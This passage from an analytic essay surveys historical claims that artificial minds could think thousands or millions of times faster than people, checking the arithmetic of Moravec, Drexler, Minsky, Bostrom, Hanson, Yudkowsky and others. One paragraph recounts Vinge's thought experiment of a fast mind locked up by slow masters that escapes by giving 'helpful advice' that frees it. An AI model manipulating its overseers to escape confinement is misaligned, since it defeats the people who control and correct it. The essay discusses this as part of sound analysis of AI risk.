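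Moravec did not explain where the factor of a thousand came from. It cannot be the ratio of switching speeds, because he wrote in the same 1989 article that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second and computer components billions of times, a ratio of over a million. Throughput doesn't explain it either, because the computer in the story is equivalent to one human brain and so should have no spare capacity to run a mind faster. By his 1988 estimate, a thousandfold speed-up would require 10 million billion instructions per second. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold every twenty years, so such a mind would become affordable about twenty years after one that ran at normal speed.

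Moravec used a millionfold figure only for a mind in a robot made of neutron-star matter, because nuclear reactions are about a million times faster than chemical ones. In that case he did infer the speed of thought directly from a ratio of component speeds, as the engineer K. Eric Drexler had already done for machines made of ordinary matter.

### Dates for the hardware

Moravec's forecasts depend on a target, a price and a date. In 1976 he priced a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10 at $1,000 and expected the price to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so $1 million would then buy the equivalent of a million such machines. The table's outcomes for 1986 and for the 1988 supercomputer are based on Moravec's later accounts, and the rest on published peak or test speeds.

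| Forecast made in | Target per second | Price or type | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 trillion | $1 million | 1986 | About 100 million for the money |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Supercomputer | Soon after 2008 | Early 2000s |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Personal computer | About 2028 | 2017, with a graphics card |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Supercomputer | By 2008 | Ten times the target in 2008 |
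| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | Before 2030 | Roughly met in 2025 |

Moravec's first forecast was wrong by a factor of about 10,000, partly because he priced only processors and memory, while the workstations of 1986 came with screens and disks. His later forecasts were fairly accurate.

The last row needs some qualification. In January 2025 Nvidia launched two graphics cards, the RTX 5080 at $999 and the RTX 5090 at $1,999. Their peak rates are about 56 trillion and 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second. A thousand dollars in 1998 bought about as much as $2,000 in 2025, so the RTX 5090 meets Moravec's target when prices are adjusted for inflation. But these are launch prices, and they don't include the rest of the computer.

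Moravec's MIPS also measured how fast a processor runs ordinary programs. A desktop processor with 16 cores at 5 GHz, completing two or three instructions per cycle in each core, reaches about 200,000 MIPS, a five-hundredth of the target. The graphics card reaches its much higher figure by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. It seems the fairer test of Moravec's estimate, because he started from edge detection, which repeats the same arithmetic at every point of an image. The processor is the fairer test for programs with long chains of steps that depend on earlier results. Faster clocks contributed little to either figure, since clock speeds had almost stopped rising by the mid-2000s.

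Memory is further behind. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of the 100 million megabytes that Moravec thought the brain holds. Buying 100 million megabytes of working memory would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2025.

### What the machines could do

Moravec expected human-level machines to arrive later than cheap hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with brains of 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, two decades after his date for the hardware.

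His forecasts for particular abilities were mixed. In 1989 he expected general-purpose robots in factories by about 2000 and in homes later, with programs for cleaning bathrooms, cooking meals and servicing cars. In 2026 the robots that most households can buy still vacuum floors or mow lawns. He also guessed that by 2030 the AI industry would be selling "superb intellectual capabilities", which robots could then use. That forecast looks much more accurate, since AI systems now write software, hold fluent conversations and solve research problems in mathematics.

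Moravec had predicted roughly this order in 1998. He compared advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers did become good at theorem proving before hand-eye coordination, but they became good at conversation, at least in writing, earlier than his placement of social interaction on the peaks suggests.

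It is harder to judge whether a lack of computing power held AI back. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), apparently by his adviser John McCarthy, argues that existing ideas might be inadequate even with a billion times the power, and that existing computers might be sufficient with good enough programs. Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computation, and that other fields might lack knowledge instead. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge.

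Today's AI systems acquire that knowledge through training, which takes far more computation than his estimate for the brain suggests. At his figure of 100 trillion operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 300 times as many, to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Moravec had expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own brains and then copy the results into each machine. A supercomputer running at a thousand times his estimate for the brain would have needed more than six years to train GPT-4.

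## Drexler, Vinge and Minsky: minds a million times faster

Moravec never explained why his imaginary surgeon's patient would think a thousand times faster. Drexler (1986) did give a derivation for the better-known claim that an artificial mind could think a million times faster than a person. In *Engines of Creation*, he compared electronic parts with neurons, as von Neumann had, and argued that a whole brain built from the faster parts would be correspondingly faster.

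His appears to be the earliest clear statement of the argument applied to machines. A version had already appeared in Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980), in which creatures on a neutron star live a million times faster than people because their bodies run on nuclear reactions instead of chemical ones.

### Good's millionfold ratio

The million-to-one ratio is older than the claim that minds could run a million times faster. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980. He put their likely advantage over the brain in pulse speed at "say a million", which implies a neuron that fires 1,000 times a second.

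Good put the human cortex at five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each, and concluded that a machine of superhuman intelligence would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He did not infer that it would think a million times faster. Simple arithmetic supports his conclusion. A circuit that is a million times faster than a neuron can do the work of a million neurons if it needs one pulse for each, so it would take 5,000 such circuits just to keep pace with the cortex. If it needs one pulse for each synapse instead, and each neuron has a thousand synapses, it would take five million circuits.

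He allowed, however, that a machine with reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations, because neurons are unreliable and much of the brain's activity may go to redundancy.

Good's essay is famous for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The explosion comes from better designs and does not require faster thinking. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they might be able to build a far more capable one for twice the money. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

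### Drexler's electronic brain

*Engines of Creation* introduced many readers to nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would put each atom in its place. In his chapter on thinking machines, he asked how fast a brain made this way could run.

Drexler makes what he calls a crude comparison between brains and electronics. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, while experimental electronic switches of the time responded in roughly 10 picoseconds, about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electrical signals travel about a million times faster. A copied brain can run no faster than its slowest process allows, so Drexler uses the smaller ratio and estimates a speed-up of about a million.

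He was right to use the smaller ratio. His figure for nerve signals was too high for the brain, whose own long fibres reach only about 6 metres per second. Signals in a copper cable travel 25 million times as fast, although very thin wires would reduce that advantage somewhat.

The gap between Drexler's two ratios also matters, because a neuron does more than a switch. At a millionfold speed-up, a response that takes a neuron 1 ms must take 1 ns, which allows 100 switching steps of 10 picoseconds each. Adding 10,000 inputs in pairs takes 14 rounds. If each addition takes ten switching steps, the sum takes 140 steps, or 1.4 ns, which is slightly too long. A circuit that added the inputs' currents on a shared wire would easily finish within 1 ns.

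All of this depends on Drexler's proposal to give every neuron and synapse its own hardware. Because real synapses change as a person learns, he would place a tiny computer and an assembler beside each artificial synapse to rebuild it in response to the signals passing through. He expects the result to behave almost exactly like a brain. No processor has to work through the neurons in turn, so the design avoids the problem that used up Turing's margin of safety, but it needs an enormous amount of machinery.

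Builders who copied a brain also wouldn't have to understand intelligence, but they would have to know which details of the brain matter and be able to measure them. In 1986 biologists published the first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, that of a worm with about 300 neurons. Even that diagram did not give the strengths of the connections.

Drexler thought the copy might fit into less than a cubic centimetre. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 11 times as wide, so signals in the copy would have about an eleventh of the distance to travel. He therefore raised the possible speed-up to more than ten million times, then lowered it because of heat.

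### Fifteen megawatts in a coffee mug

Drexler describes a "conservative" machine that runs a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times as much heat. It is a block of sapphire about the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels. Cables supply 15 megawatts, and three tons of water a minute flow in through one pipe and out through another, boiling hot. These figures are consistent, since 15 megawatts heats 50 kilograms of water a second by about 72 °C, enough to bring it from room temperature nearly to boiling.

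His figure implies a brain that uses 15 watts. With the more usual 20 watts, and the same energy for each event as in a neuron, the result is

20 watts × 1,000,000 = 20 megawatts

The speed-up raises the power but not the energy each thought takes, since the same events happen in less time. A year of thinking takes about 175 kilowatt-hours, whether a brain does it in a year or a machine does it in 32 seconds. That is perhaps thirty dollars' worth of electricity at household prices, so the main difficulty is removing the heat from something so small.

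A larger machine would be easier to cool, and Drexler's ratios allow for one. An impulse at 6 metres per second crosses 10 centimetres of brain in about 17 ms. A mind a million times faster would have 17 ns for the equivalent crossing, and in that time a signal in good cable, at half the speed of light, travels 2.5 metres. The machine could therefore be up to 25 times as wide as a brain without its longest connections slowing it down, provided its wires were as fast as that cable.

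More efficient parts would help much more. The power needed is 20 watts multiplied by the speed-up and by the energy per event relative to a neuron's.

| Energy per event, relative to a neuron | Power for a millionfold speed-up | Speed-up with 20 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 gigawatts | 0.1 |
| 1 | 20 megawatts | 1,000 |
| One thousandth | 20 kilowatts | 1 million |
| One millionth | 20 watts | 1 billion |

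The top row uses von Neumann's 1958 figures for transistors and assumes that neurons fire at their average rate. A copy of a brain built from those transistors and run a million times faster would have drawn about two-fifths of the electricity the United States uses today. The last row is far beyond any existing technology but breaks no law that von Neumann knew of, because he had calculated that a neuron uses about 100 billion times the least energy physics allows for a decision. The last column assumes that switching and signal speeds don't limit the speedup to a lower figure, though at a billionfold they certainly would.

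Drexler later designed more efficient parts on paper, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he calculated that a mechanical computer made of sliding molecular rods could execute about 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. If Moravec was right that 10¹⁴ instructions per second match a brain, a mind a million times faster would need 10²⁰ instructions per second, which would take Drexler's computer about 10 kilowatts. Nobody has built such a computer, or a general-purpose assembler that could make one.

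According to Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes of a conversation with Drexler, the book was an attempt to work out roughly where the limits of future technology lie. On that reading, the sapphire block is an argument about what physics permits, without a predicted date. But Drexler writes that such machines "will" work this way, so it is easy to see why people took it as a forecast.

He also says that in ten seconds the machine would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. That is right for thinking time, since ten seconds sped up a million-fold is ten million seconds, or about 350 such days.

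### Minsky's half-minute year

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the foreword to Drexler's book and later supervised his doctorate. In it he anticipated virus-sized machines working at speeds "which none of us can yet appreciate", and intelligent machines with trillions of tiny processors working in parallel.

Eight years later he gave a number. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for *Scientific American*, observes that events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells. "Hence", he continues, people could design artificial minds that think a million times faster than they do. To such a mind, half a minute might seem as long as a year and an hour as long as a lifetime. The arithmetic is correct:

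31.6 million seconds in a year ÷ 1,000,000 = 31.6 seconds

1 hour × 1,000,000 = 114 years

That is almost exactly the 115 years he gives, earlier in the article, as the natural limit of human life.

Minsky's "hence" does not follow from chip speed alone, since the chips of 1994 were already that fast and did not think. The inference also needs Drexler's assumption that builders can reproduce the brain's organisation in fast parts, all working at once. Minsky gives some support for this assumption elsewhere. He expects nanotechnology to produce computers as small as synapses, and he argues that a copy needs only enough of each part's function to have the right effects on the other parts. He does not see manufacturing as an obstacle either, since a million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, would produce a trillion parts in about 17 minutes.

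Minsky cites experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, in which people never learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, a person learning twelve hours a day for a hundred years would retain about three billion bits. A mind a million times faster would learn as much in 26 minutes. Memorising the complete works of Shakespeare would take a person at least four years and the faster mind just over a minute.

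But it could learn that quickly only from material already in electronic form. A spoken sentence that lasted five seconds would take 58 days of its subjective time, and a chemical reaction that takes an hour would still take an hour. A fast mind that depended on the outside world for new information would spend most of its subjective time waiting.

Minsky thought that a brain, however long it lives, must reach some limit to what it can learn and would then need more capacity. He also wrote that every machine yet built lacked dozens or hundreds of the ingredients of human thought. He gave no date for a mind a million times faster than ours, saying only that people "could" design one once they knew what they needed to build.

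### Vinge's dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, had already distinguished a mind's speed from its quality. Vinge (1993) argues in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people could no longer foresee events once superhuman intelligence had been created. He also uses a speed ratio of a million, in his reply to Drexler's suggestion that people could use such an intelligence safely by confining it.

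Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He says that over some years of their own time, the readers would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The masters would have very little time to notice, because a year of the readers' planning would take only about half a minute of the masters' time.

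He calls this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind of human quality that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind with a higher clock speed, though he admits that it is hard to say precisely what. To show the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a millionfold speed-up, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge plainly expects the answer to be no, although he allows that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change it.

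The example works because dogs can't even begin to learn algebra, however much time they have. People are a less clear case, because they can often solve a problem if they have another week or a notebook. A human mind running a million times faster could achieve a great deal that no person can, as long as the work was of a kind people can do at all.

In *Genius dogs*, a message to an online mailing list, Nick Bostrom (1997) also asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. He pointed out that any person of normal intelligence, given enough scrap paper, can act as a universal computer by following a program by hand. In principle, then, a fast enough person could carry out every step of a superintelligent program, but a dog could not.

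A million-fold speed-up is far from enough. Someone who completes one step every ten seconds would complete 100,000 steps a second after the speed-up. If the program needs Moravec's 100 trillion instructions for each second of thought, this person would take almost 32 years of outside time to produce one second of thought. The intelligence would also be in the program rather than in the person following it, and someone would still have to write that program.

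Ratios of component speeds are therefore relevant only to Vinge's weak kind of superhumanity. He complained that most speculation assumed this kind, and believed the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind.

He also wrote that a builder without enough hardware might still produce a human-level mind by accepting one that was "literally slow". How slow it would be depends on how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons compute so much that the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. A thought that takes a person half a second would take about eight minutes on hardware a thousand times too weak, and nearly 160 years with the larger shortfall. Both figures assume the same transistors, which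 switch far faster than neurons.

Unlike Drexler and Minsky, Vinge predicted when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Going mainly by the steady growth of computing power, he wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### The speed explosion

Good argued that machines would become better designers. A related argument is that they would become faster designers, because fast minds would design faster chips, run on those chips, and so design the next generation sooner.

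An early mathematical version comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, imagined a research community of human-level AIs that takes four years to double its own speed. The next doubling then takes two years, the one after that takes one, and so on. The total is

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 years

Within eight years the speed would exceed any finite value, a moment Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving AI five to ten years after that. He also estimated that hardware for a machine of near-human ability would cost about $100,000 by 2005.

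Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, made the argument more briefly in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). If computing speed doubles every two years when people do the research, it should double every two *subjective* years when AIs do it. Each doubling would then take half as long as the one before, starting at two years, so the series would end after four years. He gave 2021 as the date when computers would match the brain's processing power, and later marked the essay as obsolete.

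The philosopher David Chalmers called this a speed explosion in 2010 and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that either could happen without the other, though the two would reinforce each other. He presented the speed explosion as conditional, supposing that processing speed keeps doubling indefinitely and that human-level AIs take over the design work.

A millionfold speed-up requires twenty doublings. On Yudkowsky's assumptions, all twenty happen within four years, and speed becomes infinite about two minutes after the twentieth. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

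| Assumption | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|
| People design every generation | 40 years |
| AIs design every generation, and all the work speeds up | 4 years |
| As above, but each generation includes 6 months of manufacturing and testing | 13 years |
| As in the 4-year case, but each doubling takes twice as much design work as the last | 40 years |
| As in the 4-year case, but hardware reaches its limit at 32 times the original speed | Never |

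In the 13-year case, I have taken six months of each two-year generation as time that no amount of thinking shortens.

Each generation takes at least those months, so progress becomes very fast but never explosive. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, accepts that AIs would need some time for physical tests and experiments. It also repeats a more modest form of the speed claim, that machine superintelligences running on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people.

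In the 40-year case with AI designers, each doubling of speed takes twice as much effort as the one before. Designers who are twice as fast therefore need the same amount of time for each doubling, and speed grows no faster than it did with human designers.

The last row drops the assumption that faster hardware can always be found. Five doublings take just under four years and leave the designers 32 times as fast as people. They can then spend centuries of subjective time on the next chip without making it any faster, because thinking faster does not change a physical limit. The argument also depends on chip speed doubling. If chips only became cheaper, more AIs could work on a problem, but that would help only with work they can divide among themselves.

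Vinge gave a different reason hardware might level off. He wrote that if nobody created machine intelligence, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. A physical limit, by contrast, could stop hardware progress even with AI designers at work, and Good's explosion could still go ahead if those designers found better programs for existing chips.

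## Bostrom and later writers: 200 hertz against two gigahertz

Nick Bostrom, who had asked in 1997 what would become of a sped-up dog, gave the comparison its best-known modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The passage, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, sets a neuron's peak firing rate of about 200 Hz beside a microprocessor's clock rate of about 2 GHz:

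2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

Bostrom calls the gap between 200 hertz and two gigahertz seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten million. Von Neumann and McCulloch had both used the same figure for the neuron, 200 a second, in the 1940s, when a vacuum tube could switch a million times a second. The ratio has therefore grown from von Neumann's 5,000 entirely because machines became faster.

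Nine years earlier, Kurzweil (2005) had given a similar ratio in *The Singularity Is Near*, writing that basic neural events are several million times slower than electronic circuits. He concluded that people can take in very little new information compared with the rapidly growing stock of human knowledge. That doesn't follow from slow parts alone, because enough of them working at once can handle any amount of information. Kurzweil knew that the brain works in parallel, and his list of differences between brains and computers puts massive parallelism directly after slow circuits.

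Bostrom used the ratio much as von Neumann and Feldman had, to argue that the brain must work in parallel and in short chains of steps. He added that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to divide into parallel parts. A mind could therefore do many tasks far more efficiently if it combined the brain's pattern recognition with fast serial processing, which would make it a differently built mind rather than a sped-up human one.

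### Neither number is a unit of thought

A neuron's peak firing rate measures how often it can send an impulse, not how soon it responds. When a signal takes 1.41 ms to pass between closely coupled cells, about 700 successive steps can fit in a second. The 200 Hz figure is also not a firm peak, since some human cells can sustain well over 300 Hz.

The clock rate is a worse guide. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post, points out that nothing useful on a graphics chip happens in one clock cycle. Its example is Nvidia's A100, which AI companies have used widely. Reading from the nearest cache, a small memory on the chip, takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next takes 200 to 350. The post puts a cycle at roughly a nanosecond.

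| Event on the chip | Time | Ratio to 5 ms between impulses | Ratio to a 1.41 ms response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycle at 2 GHz | 0.5 ns | 10 million | 2.8 million |
| Clock cycle at 1 GHz | 1 ns | 5 million | 1.4 million |
| Reading the nearest cache | 30 ns | 170,000 | 47,000 |
| Reading the next cache | 200 to 350 ns | 14,000 to 25,000 | 4,000 to 7,000 |

If each step of a calculation must fetch data from the second cache, Bostrom's speed advantage of seven orders of magnitude shrinks to about four. A neuron doesn't have this delay because its connection strengths are stored at the synapses where signals arrive. The chip can have thousands of reads under way at once, which raises its throughput but does not shorten a chain of dependent steps. A thought would also take far more than one read.

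### A brain the size of a dwarf planet

Bostrom also compares signal speeds, with axons at 120 m/s or less and light at 300 million m/s, a ratio of 2.5 million. He uses signal speed to derive a limit on how large a system can be. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 ms, each leg can take 5 ms, in which an impulse at 120 m/s covers 60 centimetres. A sphere 60 centimetres across has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, the figure Bostrom gives.

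For an electronic system he gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, and a signal that crosses it in 5 ms travels at 210 million m/s. He seems to have used the speed of light in glass fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the sphere would be 1,500 kilometres across.

Bostrom's figure for the brain is far too high, because impulses in its long fibres reach only about 6 m/s. At that speed, an impulse covers 3 centimetres in 5 ms. A sphere 3 centimetres wide holds about 14 cubic centimetres, roughly a hundredth of the volume of a human brain. Human brains therefore fail his 10 ms condition, so human thought evidently doesn't require it.

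### Speed superintelligence

Bostrom calls a very fast mind a "speed superintelligence". In *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo summarises Bostrom's definition as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Vinge had called a similar idea "weak superhumanity".

Bostrom writes that the simplest case would be a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes Bostrom's passage, in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

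The sums are about right. At a ten-thousandfold speed-up, a book that normally takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds. A four-hour afternoon would amount to 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years of continuous work, which is enough for a thesis. At a millionfold speed-up, eight hours would amount to 913 years of continuous work, or 4,000 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

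Bostrom is less accurate about a falling teacup, which he says a mind running at ten thousand times human speed would watch for several hours. A cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes to the fast mind. For the fall to seem like three hours, the cup would have to drop nearly six metres. Bostrom adds that the mind would have time to order a replacement before the crash, though next-day delivery would seem to take 27 years.

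Bostrom assumes these speed-ups and doesn't derive them from the ratio of 200 Hz to 2 GHz. He also acknowledges that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of computers in 2014, and that only the best supercomputers were within the range of plausible estimates for the brain. On those estimates, even a supercomputer would have had little or no spare capacity to run an emulation faster than a person.

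Other writers did treat the component ratio as a speed of thought. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay defending the idea of very rapid progress, starts from the same two numbers and imagines a mind ten million times faster than ours. The essay says this mind would live through the time since the founding of Rome in about two hours, which is roughly correct. It gives 2,400 years for the time since the dinosaurs, a figure at least a hundred times too long, because the first dinosaurs lived only about 240 million years ago. It also suggests that a superintelligence might have decades to think while a single neuron fires, but at ten million times human speed, the 5 ms between two impulses would give it 14 hours.

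### Hanson's price of speed

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) imagines an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap and do most of the work. He reasons that because the brain is so parallel, an em with twice as many processors can run about twice as fast. The cost of running an em would then be proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed.

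So one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed and does about as much work. But the single fast em can keep a whole project in its head and finish it sooner, so Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast.

Faster ems also have to be closer together to talk comfortably, because signals between them must take less time than their own reactions. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, an em a thousand times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so the limit is 15 kilometres, the distance Hanson gives. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres.

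He puts the typical speed at about a thousand times human speed. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he related this speed to the length of a career. He expects the em economy to double in size roughly every month. At a thousand times human speed, a month lasts a subjective century (more precisely, 83 years), after which an em needs to retire. Slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

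Hanson's figure of a thousand is thus a guess about the speed an economy would choose, and a million-fold speedup would still be available to anyone who needed it. The assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed seems safer at a thousand. If a neural step takes 1.41 ms, an em at a thousand times human speed has 1.4 microseconds to compute each step and pass on the results, about the time a message takes to travel between two machines in a modern supercomputer. At a million times human speed, it has 1.4 ns, less than an A100 needs to read its nearest cache. Hanson expects hardware built specially for emulation, which would help, but he has no measurements of such hardware.

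He also denies that fast ems would do much for economic growth. A given budget buys the same amount of work whether it pays for a few fast minds or many slow ones. In his account, growth speeds up mainly because factories can produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

### A thousand operations for every spike

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares keep the component ratio but reduce it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire, at their fastest, a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement, explain the discount. Suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. At a billion operations a second,

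1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

and a machine could still think ten thousand times faster than a person.

The division is correct, but a hundred spikes a second is too low for the fastest neurons. Human fast-spiking cells can sustain 338 Hz, which reduces the speed-up to about 3,000, and using a response time of 1.41 ms reduces it to about 1,400. But a billion operations a second is a clock rate, and single gates switch much faster. Juneja and colleagues report a gate delay of 3.24 ps. A thousand such delays take 3.24 ns, so such a circuit would respond over 400,000 times faster than a neuron. Ten thousand is a reasonable figure between these estimates.

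Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand operations cover only the passing on of a spike. They leave out the work of deciding whether to fire, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that required a chain of well over a thousand operations. The two do not claim that a thousand operations would simulate a neuron down to its chemistry, and they admit that the simplest device of this type, with its rules wired in permanently, could not learn. They aim to show how fast human-style thinking could run in principle.

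The discount accounts for the number of steps in sequence but not the number of neurons, so each neuron needs its own circuit, as in Drexler's design. Yudkowsky and Soares write that hardware existing in 2025 would be enough, which is true of the transistors but not of any computer that people had built from them. At a few hundred transistors per neuron, a brain would need tens of trillions of transistors, or a few hundred of the largest chips, not counting those for the synapses.

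### Kelly on "thinkism"

Even a mind that thought ten thousand times faster might not get results ten thousand times sooner. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this objection in a blog post, *Thinkism*. Kelly (2008) was replying to a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how proteins fold, orders some by courier and has working nanotechnology a few days later. He called the mistake "a confusion between intelligence and work".

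Kelly argued that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because those papers don't contain the necessary data. Getting the data takes experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Computer models can run fast, but researchers have to test them against the real thing, at its own pace. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science considerably, but denied that discoveries would arrive almost at once.

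A project that is part thinking and part waiting makes the objection precise. Suppose a biology project takes ten years. Eight of them, or 96 months, go into planning, analysis and writing. The other 24 months are spent waiting for eight experiments of three months each, and every experiment depends on the result of the one before. If a fast mind does the thinking s times faster, the project takes

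96 ÷ s + 24 months

The table also gives the time if the project needs fewer experiments.

| Speed-up of thinking | Eight experiments | Four experiments | One experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 months | 108 months | 99 months |
| 10 | 34 months | 22 months | 13 months |
| 100 | 25 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 1 million | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |

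With eight experiments, the first hundredfold speed-up saves almost eight years. Going from a hundredfold to a millionfold saves another month. Even an infinitely fast thinker could make the project at most five times as fast.

### Fewer experiments, smaller ones and simulated ones

The other columns show why this doesn't settle the matter. *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, argues that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. A fast mind also has time to prepare. At ten thousand times human speed, it could do 800 years of thinking, a hundred times as much as the original project required, in 29 days. If that preparation removes even one experiment, it saves two months overall.

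The essay also suggests running experiments in parallel and making them smaller. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. It proposes dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A weight takes 3.4 seconds to fall 56 metres, and the grain takes 4.5 milliseconds to fall a tenth of a millimetre, so the small drop could be done about 750 times during one large drop.

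Running experiments in parallel raises throughput, but it cannot shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the previous result. The example has eight such experiments in sequence. If a researcher could design all eight in advance, they could run at the same time and take three months in total. Shrinking an experiment speeds up falling and mixing, but a cell that takes a day to divide still takes a day in a volume of 23 nanolitres.

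Simulation might replace some of the waiting. *Think Twice* predicts that fast minds will run any process they understand at millions of times its natural speed. Computers can already do this for a bridge or a planet's orbit, but they are far too slow to do it for the molecules in a cell. A good graphics card takes about a day to simulate a microsecond of a small protein's motion, so one second would take around 2,700 years. A useful simulation of a cell therefore has to leave out almost all the detail, and researchers have to find out by experiment which details it can omit. Kelly's point still applies to those experiments, although researchers need to test a good model only once and can then use it many times.

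Protein folding, which featured in the scenario Kelly mocked, offers some support to each side. DeepMind's AlphaFold program can predict the shape of many proteins within minutes or hours, while laboratory work might take months. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined over several decades.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate the combined effect. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines millions of AI systems that are cleverer than Nobel Prize winners and work at 10 to 100 times human speed, a range he based on how quickly systems at the time read and wrote a page. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little.

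Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. An air force without planes gains little from more pilots. He lists the speed of the outside world, data, and the willingness of people and governments to change as possible limits. Some systems are also chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only six days.

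He nevertheless thinks biology has often been short of ideas. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. *Think Twice* makes the same argument with hot-air balloons, which the ancient Egyptians had the materials to build. In such cases people lacked the idea, and faster or better thinkers could have had it sooner. It is hard to know how common these cases are, because discoveries look easier once someone has made them.

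Amodei estimates that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. He is very sceptical of 100 years' progress in a single year but open to 1,000 years' progress in 5 to 10, which would be at least as fast a rate. The two views are consistent if some delays are fixed. If a chain of dependent experiments takes three years, parallel work cannot produce its result in one, but ten years leaves time for three such chains in succession, with thousands of others running alongside.

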